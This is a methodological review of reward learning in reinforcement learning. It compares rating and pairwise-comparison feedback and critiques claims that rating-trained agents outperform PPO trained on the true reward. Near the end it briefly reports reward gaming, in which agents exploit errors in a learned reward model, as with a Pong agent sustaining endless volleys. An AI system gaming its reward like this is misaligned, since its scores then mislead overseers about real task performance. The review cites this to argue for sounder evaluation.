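Comparisons did have an advantage when feedback was scarce. As the dataset shrank, performance dropped noticeably with ratings but relatively little with comparisons. Metz and colleagues urge caution because they drew the small datasets from the full one after using its range of returns to set the rating scale. The result also applies only to regression, and training with a classification or ranking loss might have made better use of the same few ratings.

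Metz and colleagues also excluded from the simulation comparisons between segments whose returns differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation. The two kinds of feedback differ most on these pairs, because people find them slow and difficult to compare, but grades also contain the least information about them. The noise was mild on comparisons too, since it changed an answer only if it reversed the order of the two returns. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate human errors such as pressing the wrong button.

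### When comparing beats scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people compare two items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher. If they did, asking for scores would always be at least as informative as asking for comparisons. The study used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numerical answers or to choose the larger of two. They turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

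The table uses the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their error is how often workers disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time when comparing | Median time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
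| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than rating them in six of the seven tasks, so people don't seem to compare by silently scoring both items. Comparing was also faster in all seven, which appears to contradict White and colleagues.

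Much of the contradiction disappears when the times are divided by the number of answers. The times in the table are for a whole task, and the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs. The age task had ten photographs. If each appeared in one pair, workers took about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per age. For the ten piano notes, each kind of answer took about 13 seconds. White and colleagues' participants also got through more clips when comparing (17.4 a minute) than when rating (14 a minute). In both studies, comparing was faster per item but not clearly faster per answer. Choosing between "good" and "bad" is also much quicker than estimating an age or a distance.

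Shah and colleagues also asked how accurate the final estimates would be. In their model, a score is an item's true quality plus random noise with variance σ_c². A comparison shows only whether the difference between two qualities, plus noise with variance σ², is positive. With n answers about d items, each item gets n/d scores, so the average squared error per item is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

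For comparisons, the best achievable worst-case error is provably σ²d/n times a factor whose upper and lower limits depend on the noise and the range of qualities, but not on n or d. Once there are enough answers, the choice between ratings and comparisons therefore depends mainly on how noisy each one is.

The limits are too far apart to show which method is better in most practical cases. If qualities run from -1 to 1 and σ = 1, the formulas in the 2014 paper give limits of about 0.00002 and 10,000 for the factor. Comparing is then certain to be better only if the standard deviation of the noise in the scores is at least about 100 times that of the noise in the comparisons.

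A large-sample calculation is more informative when the items are close in quality relative to the noise. The factor for comparisons is then about π/4, or 0.79, so comparing has a lower squared error per answer than scoring if σ² is less than 1.27σ_c². If people silently scored both items, σ² would be 2σ_c², and comparing would have a 57% larger squared error than scoring. Comparing therefore needs the improvement in accuracy that the experiments found. Per clip watched, it needs a larger improvement, with σ² below 0.64σ_c², because each comparison uses two clips.

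Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time for three tasks. Comparisons gave a clearly lower squared error than scores for distances and a somewhat lower one for pitch, while scores gave a negligibly lower error for spelling mistakes. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. Clips of an agent have no known answers, but researchers could repeat some clips and pairs to see how consistent people are.

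### Rating and comparing the same responses

The most direct test on language-model data is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), in which Wang and colleagues had the same annotators rate responses and then compare them. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on the ratings scored 93.0, and one trained on the comparisons scored 92.7 when the loss for each pair was multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, which annotators graded from "slightly better" to "much better". With the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the direction of the preference, the score was 91.5. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels.

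Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons scored 93.7, better than training on either alone. White and colleagues had suggested this order for agents. The labels weren't independent, though, because annotators compared the responses right after rating them, which may have made their comparisons more careful than usual.

RewardBench has since lost much of its value as a test. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, because top scores exceed 95% and some of its questions contain accidental clues to the answer. Their dataset has over 40,000 graded comparisons but no matching set of ratings, so researchers can't use it to repeat the comparison of ratings with preferences.

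Grading the strength of a preference can bring back the problem that annotators use a scale differently. Annotators from one company mostly chose "better", while those from another, who worked on languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". The difference could come from how the companies trained their annotators or from easier prompts. Asking only which of two responses is better avoids a difference in grading caused by training.

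### What counts as an equal budget?

A comparison between ratings and preferences can give each method the same number of answers, clips or minutes. The average speeds in White and colleagues' study show that this choice matters a great deal.

| Fixed budget | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers | 300 clips, 21 minutes | 600 clips, 34 minutes |
| 300 clips watched | 300 answers, 21 minutes | 150 answers, 17 minutes |
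| 30 minutes | 421 answers, 421 clips | 261 answers, 522 clips |

Time is the fairest measure of feedback when people provide it, because their time is usually the main cost. White and colleagues used this measure in their user study. If ratings and preferences are instead compared at an equal number of answers, preferences get twice as many clips and, at these speeds, 61% more time. Kharyal and colleagues found that R4 achieved higher average returns than PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, but they set the budget by number of answers, which favored the preference-based methods. The size of that advantage is unclear, because a person would need longer to choose among R4's 10 to 17 grades than between "good" and "bad".

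The number of different clips matters more when clips are hard to produce, for instance on a real robot. Reusing a clip in several comparisons can make this number much smaller than the number of clips watched. When a vision-language model gives the feedback, as in the tests where ERL-VLM mostly beat preferences from the same model, the relevant measures are the number of queries and the number of images in each.

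The budget should also include answers that the researchers discard. Wang and colleagues removed 10% of their HelpSteer2 comparison tasks because annotators disagreed too much, and then 22% of the rest because the average preference was close to zero. About 30% of the compared pairs never reached the Bradley-Terry models, although people had spent time on them. In simulations such as Metz and colleagues', removing near-ties takes no annotator time, because the returns are available before any comparison is made.

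## Ratings compared with training on the true reward

Benchmark tasks have an environment reward, so researchers can train an agent on it directly and compare that agent with one trained on ratings. Wu and colleagues report that, with a suitable number of grades, agents trained with their joint loss beat PPO trained on the environment reward in all six tasks, even though a grade keeps only part of the information in the reward.

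They describe this result with varying confidence. In the abstract, they write that their method surpasses traditional reinforcement learning "in some cases". In the results section, they report that it does so in every environment, and in the conclusion they call the improvements over standard PPO "significant". They chart the returns with standard errors over 10 runs but give no table or significance test, so readers can only estimate the margins.

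### How a learned reward can beat the real one

No agent can earn more environment reward than the best policy for that reward, but PPO doesn't always find that policy. It makes small changes to whatever the agent currently does, so it can get stuck with a clumsy gait or run out of training steps. A different reward may lead it to a policy that scores higher on the original one.

Returns are often well below the maximum. Wu and colleagues took their tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step gives a reward of at most 1, so the highest possible return is 1,000. On Cheetah, White and colleagues' method averaged between 163 and 239 in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, depending on the number of grades. Kharyal and colleagues reached 748 with R4.

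In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had already found that, on simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the environment reward. They suggest that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", because it assigned positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards.

Ball-in-cup, one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, shows how this could work. The agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and the environment gives a reward of 1 for each step the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ball lands in the cup at step 31 of a 50-step segment. The environment gives no reward for the first 30 steps, which include the swing. The reward model only has to fit a grade for the whole segment, so it may assign some of the reward to the swing. If it does, the agent gets some reward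 for a good swing even when the ball misses.

PPO can already do part of this. It trains a second network to predict the future return from each state, which helps it credit the swing for a later catch. Simulated ratings also can't help before the first catch, because a segment without a catch totals 0 and gets the lowest grade, however close the ball came. Rewarding the swing can also backfire if the agent learns to keep swinging.

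A learned reward isn't always easier to optimise than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also fitted their reward model to the exact total reward of each segment, using squared error. These totals contain more information than any grade or comparison, yet on the robot tasks the resulting agents did much worse than those trained with comparisons. They write that this is likely because the scale of the rewards varies a lot, which makes regression harder.

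Wu and colleagues' simulated rater uses almost no information that PPO lacked. It computes grades from the environment reward, and the only human contribution is the researchers' choice of thresholds for each task. If their agents did beat PPO, the result is evidence that PPO had trouble with the environment reward, but it doesn't show whether human judgement would help.

### Five attempts against one

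For each task, Wu and colleagues have five results for the joint loss, one for each scale from two to six grades, and a single result for PPO. They count a win for the joint loss if any of its five results is higher than PPO's.

Suppose the joint loss has no advantage, so that all six averages have the same true value and differ only by independent noise. PPO then comes first one time in six, and at least one rating scale beats it in 83% of tasks. The chance of this happening in all six tasks is

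$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.33$$

Wu and colleagues would have had a one in three chance of reporting wins in all six tasks even if ratings were no better than the environment reward.

Choosing the best of five averages also overstates performance. If all five have the same true value, the highest is on average about 1.16 standard errors above it. For example, Metz and colleagues trained PPO agents on the environment reward of Walker2d, another simulated walker, and five runs with the same settings scored from 3,098 to 5,860. With that much variation, an average of 10 runs has a standard error of about 8%, so the best of five such averages would be about 9% too high.

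A large enough margin would remain after this correction, which is one reason to report the numbers. Wu and colleagues could also have averaged the results over all five scales, or used one set of runs to choose a scale and reported the results from another set.

### The same settings for every reward

Wu and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method and every task. The learning rate was 0.00005. The clip parameter was 0.4, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 40% in one update.

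The best settings depend on the task and on the reward. Metz and colleagues took tuned settings from an existing library. For Walker2d, these were a learning rate of 0.00005 and a clip parameter of 0.1, and for Swimmer, 0.0006 and 0.3. The learning rate for Swimmer was 12 times as high as the one for Walker2d.

The size of the rewards may have given the joint loss an advantage unrelated to ratings. Under Wu and colleagues' logarithmic target, a "very good" segment of 50 steps has a return of 4.62, or about 0.09 per step. The environment reward is up to 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, PPO's second network must learn to predict returns of up to 100 from the environment reward, but only about 9 from the learned one. At such a low learning rate, larger values can take longer to learn. Some code rescales rewards automatically, which would remove this difference, but the paper doesn't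 mention rescaling.

Largely the same researchers tested White and colleagues' method on the same robots in two papers, and the scores show how much results can depend on settings. The table gives the method's average return with six grades and simulated ratings.

| Source and setting | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* | 798 | 235 | 200 |
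| Rose and colleagues, k = 1 | 931 | 413 | 478 |
| Rose and colleagues, k = 10 | 912 | 420 | 381 |
| Rose and colleagues, dropout test, no dropout | 673 | 343 | 454 |
| Rose and colleagues, dropout test, 5% dropout | 850 | 471 | 551 |

With k = 1, Rose and colleagues scored 17% higher on Walker and 76% higher on Cheetah than the first paper did. The value of k probably doesn't explain the gap on Walker, where every value they tried from 0.1 to 10 gave a return between 912 and 931. They didn't test k = 30, the value Wu and colleagues used.

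The number of ratings may differ too. Rose and colleagues used 1,000 for Walker and 2,000 for the other two robots, while *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* doesn't give a number. Rose and colleagues also gave their agents an exploration bonus for the first 32,000 steps, so that the first segments rated would be more varied.

Their own results vary just as much. When they changed the learning rate, the return on Walker with six grades ranged from 415 to 791. Across all their tests of the original formula, it ranged from 415 to 931, although the task, the loss and the number of grades stayed the same. They call the paper a work in progress and don't list every setting behind each table. Some of these tests had only three runs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a wide range.

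Many of these settings are for the reward model, which plain PPO doesn't have. But they show that one untuned configuration is a poor guide to how well a method can perform, and Wu and colleagues' PPO baseline used a single configuration.

The best results with learned rewards can serve as a minimum score for that baseline. R4, which trained SAC without access to the environment reward, reached 748 on Cheetah after 1 million steps, a quarter of the training that Wu and colleagues gave PPO. If PPO scored far below 748 with full access to that reward, then beating it would be weak evidence in favor of ratings. Walker and Quadruped are harder to check, because the Control Suite has several tasks for each robot and Wu and colleagues don't name the ones they used.

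### Dense and sparse rewards

A dense reward increases a little each time behaviour improves, while a sparse reward is given only for success. Feedback is much more likely to outperform a sparse reward than a dense one, because a rater can give credit for progress that a sparse reward doesn't measure.

| Study and task | Source of feedback | Environment reward | Result against the environment reward |
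|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, six robot tasks | Simulated ratings | Mostly dense | Best of five scales ahead in all six |
| Christiano and colleagues, robot tasks | 1,400 simulated comparisons | Dense | Slightly ahead |
| Christiano and colleagues, Enduro | Human comparisons | Hard to earn at first | Ahead of one algorithm, level with another |
| Metz and colleagues, ten environments | Six types of simulated feedback | Mostly dense | Level in three, well behind in some others |
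| Kharyal and colleagues, Reacher | Human ratings | Dense | Behind |
| Luu and colleagues, household tasks | Gemini's ratings | Sparse | Ahead in two of four types of task |

Luu and colleagues report the clearest improvement over a sparse reward. In their household tasks, the environment gives a reward only when the agent completes an instruction, but Gemini could rate a step "average" if it brought the agent closer to the object. Agents trained on these ratings did better than those trained on the sparse reward at picking up objects and putting them in place. Luu and colleagues suggest that the ratings drew attention to the states that matter for finishing the task. Ratings also beat a sparse reward when the real robot arm had to open a drawer. They report no such improvement in the simulated robot-arm tasks, where the environment reward was dense.

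Gemini didn't compute its ratings from the environment reward, so they could add information that the reward lacked. Human feedback can do the same. In the racing game Enduro, players score by passing other cars, and an agent that drives at random hardly ever passes one. The people in Christiano and colleagues' study tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the game's score with A3C, a standard algorithm. An agent trained on simulated comparisons, which came from the score alone, had the same difficulty as A3C.

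But the human-trained agent only did about as well as DQN, another algorithm that learns from the game's score, so the extra guidance made up for a weakness of A3C that DQN didn't have. If Wu and colleagues had compared their method with SAC as well as PPO, they could have checked whether it likewise made up for a weakness of PPO.

When the environment's reward is dense, agents trained on a learned reward more often do worse than agents trained on the true one. Metz and colleagues found that agents trained on some types of feedback matched those trained on the environment reward in three environments, but performance was significantly worse in others, such as Swimmer and Ant. They hadn't expected to beat the agents trained on the environment reward easily, because their reward models learned from segments those agents had produced at different stages of training, and the data contained no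 better behaviour.

The same reasoning makes Wu and colleagues' win surprising, because they collected all their ratings early in training, when the agent still performed poorly.

Kharyal and colleagues plot agents trained on the environment reward alongside R4, but don't claim that R4 beats them. Their user study allows a rough comparison on Reacher, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better. People rated whole-episode clips of a SAC agent, recorded while it trained on the environment reward. The clips had an average return of -13.3, even though they included the agent's early failures. The R4 agents trained on these ratings did worse, finishing with an average of -27.7.

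A difference in goals probably doesn't explain this. The participants' instructions favoured slow, controlled movement and staying near the target, and so does Reacher's reward, which penalises large torques and distance from the target. R4 also fell short of the clips' average when the ratings were simulated, finishing at -19.9 in the separate test on fixed data.

### A fairer comparison

The simplest improvement would be to try five settings for PPO too. Researchers could train it on the environment reward with each setting, compare the best one with the best rating scale, and then rerun both with new random seeds. With 10 runs per setting, this would take 60 extra runs per task, a modest addition to the about 250 rating-based agents Wu and colleagues already trained per task, counting their ablations.

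Two further experiments would help explain any remaining advantage. The first would train PPO on the environment reward multiplied by 0.1. This doesn't change which policy is best, so if PPO improved, the size of the rewards had been limiting its performance. The second would fit the same reward model to the exact returns of the segments that the simulated rater graded, then train PPO on the model's output. If these agents also beat ordinary PPO, the benefit would come from replacing the reward with a smoother one, and the grades would be unnecessary.

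If the rating-based agents begin with a period of free exploration, as Rose and colleagues' did, PPO should too. This period would be only 0.8% of a 4-million-step run, but early exploration can decide whether an agent ever finds a good gait. Researchers should also report how quickly each agent learned. Better guidance may help an agent improve sooner without raising its final score, so an advantage at 4 million steps could disappear by 10 million.

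Even a fair comparison with simulated ratings can only show that a reward is easier to learn from after a program has turned it into grades. Testing whether human judgement adds anything requires ratings from people. Human judgement did help in one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, on a four-legged robot called Ant. They told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and the agent did significantly better than with simulated feedback. The environment reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the human feedback.

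### Judging an agent without a reward

Scoring agents by the environment reward puts human raters at a disadvantage whenever they want something other than what it measures. A person who dislikes a fast but ugly run may train the agent they wanted and still get a low score. The tasks for which people most need ratings have no environment reward, so agents can't be scored this way.

Christiano and colleagues faced this problem when they taught Hopper to do backflips. They described the goal in words, gave 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and published a video of the result. The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They also taught Cheetah to run on one leg and an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars. The videos are convincing evidence that the method can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence about how reliably it does so or whether it works better than another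 method. White and colleagues' comparison of two backflipping agents has the same limitation.

The learned reward can't show how well the agent does the task, because the agent was trained to maximise it. An agent that exploits a mistake in the reward model gets a high predicted return, just like one that does the task well. The Pong agent that kept up endless volleys would have looked successful by this measure.

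A better option is to count events that the agent never trained on. For backflips, a program could count how often Hopper's body makes a full backward turn and lands on its foot. This count might make a poor training reward, since an untrained agent would always score zero and an agent might find a strange way to increase it. It can still be a good test, because the agent has had no chance to exploit it. Luu and colleagues similarly measured how often their real robot arm completed each task.

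Qualities such as smoothness can't be counted, so people have to judge them. The judges shouldn't be the researchers or the people who trained the agent, and they shouldn't know which method produced which clip. Suppose they compare 20 pairs of clips, with one clip from each method in every pair. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win at least 15 of the 20 comparisons only about 4% of the time. The pairs should come from 20 separate training runs of each method, because 20 pairs from the same two agents would show only which of those agents is better.

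Researchers can also ask the original rater to grade clips of the finished agent, mixed with clips that the rater graded earlier. The grades for the new clips show whether the agent has improved by that person's standards, and the repeated clips show whether the person's grading has drifted. Researchers should choose the clips of the finished agent at random, because an agent that lands one backflip in ten can look as good as a reliable one if they show only its best attempt.
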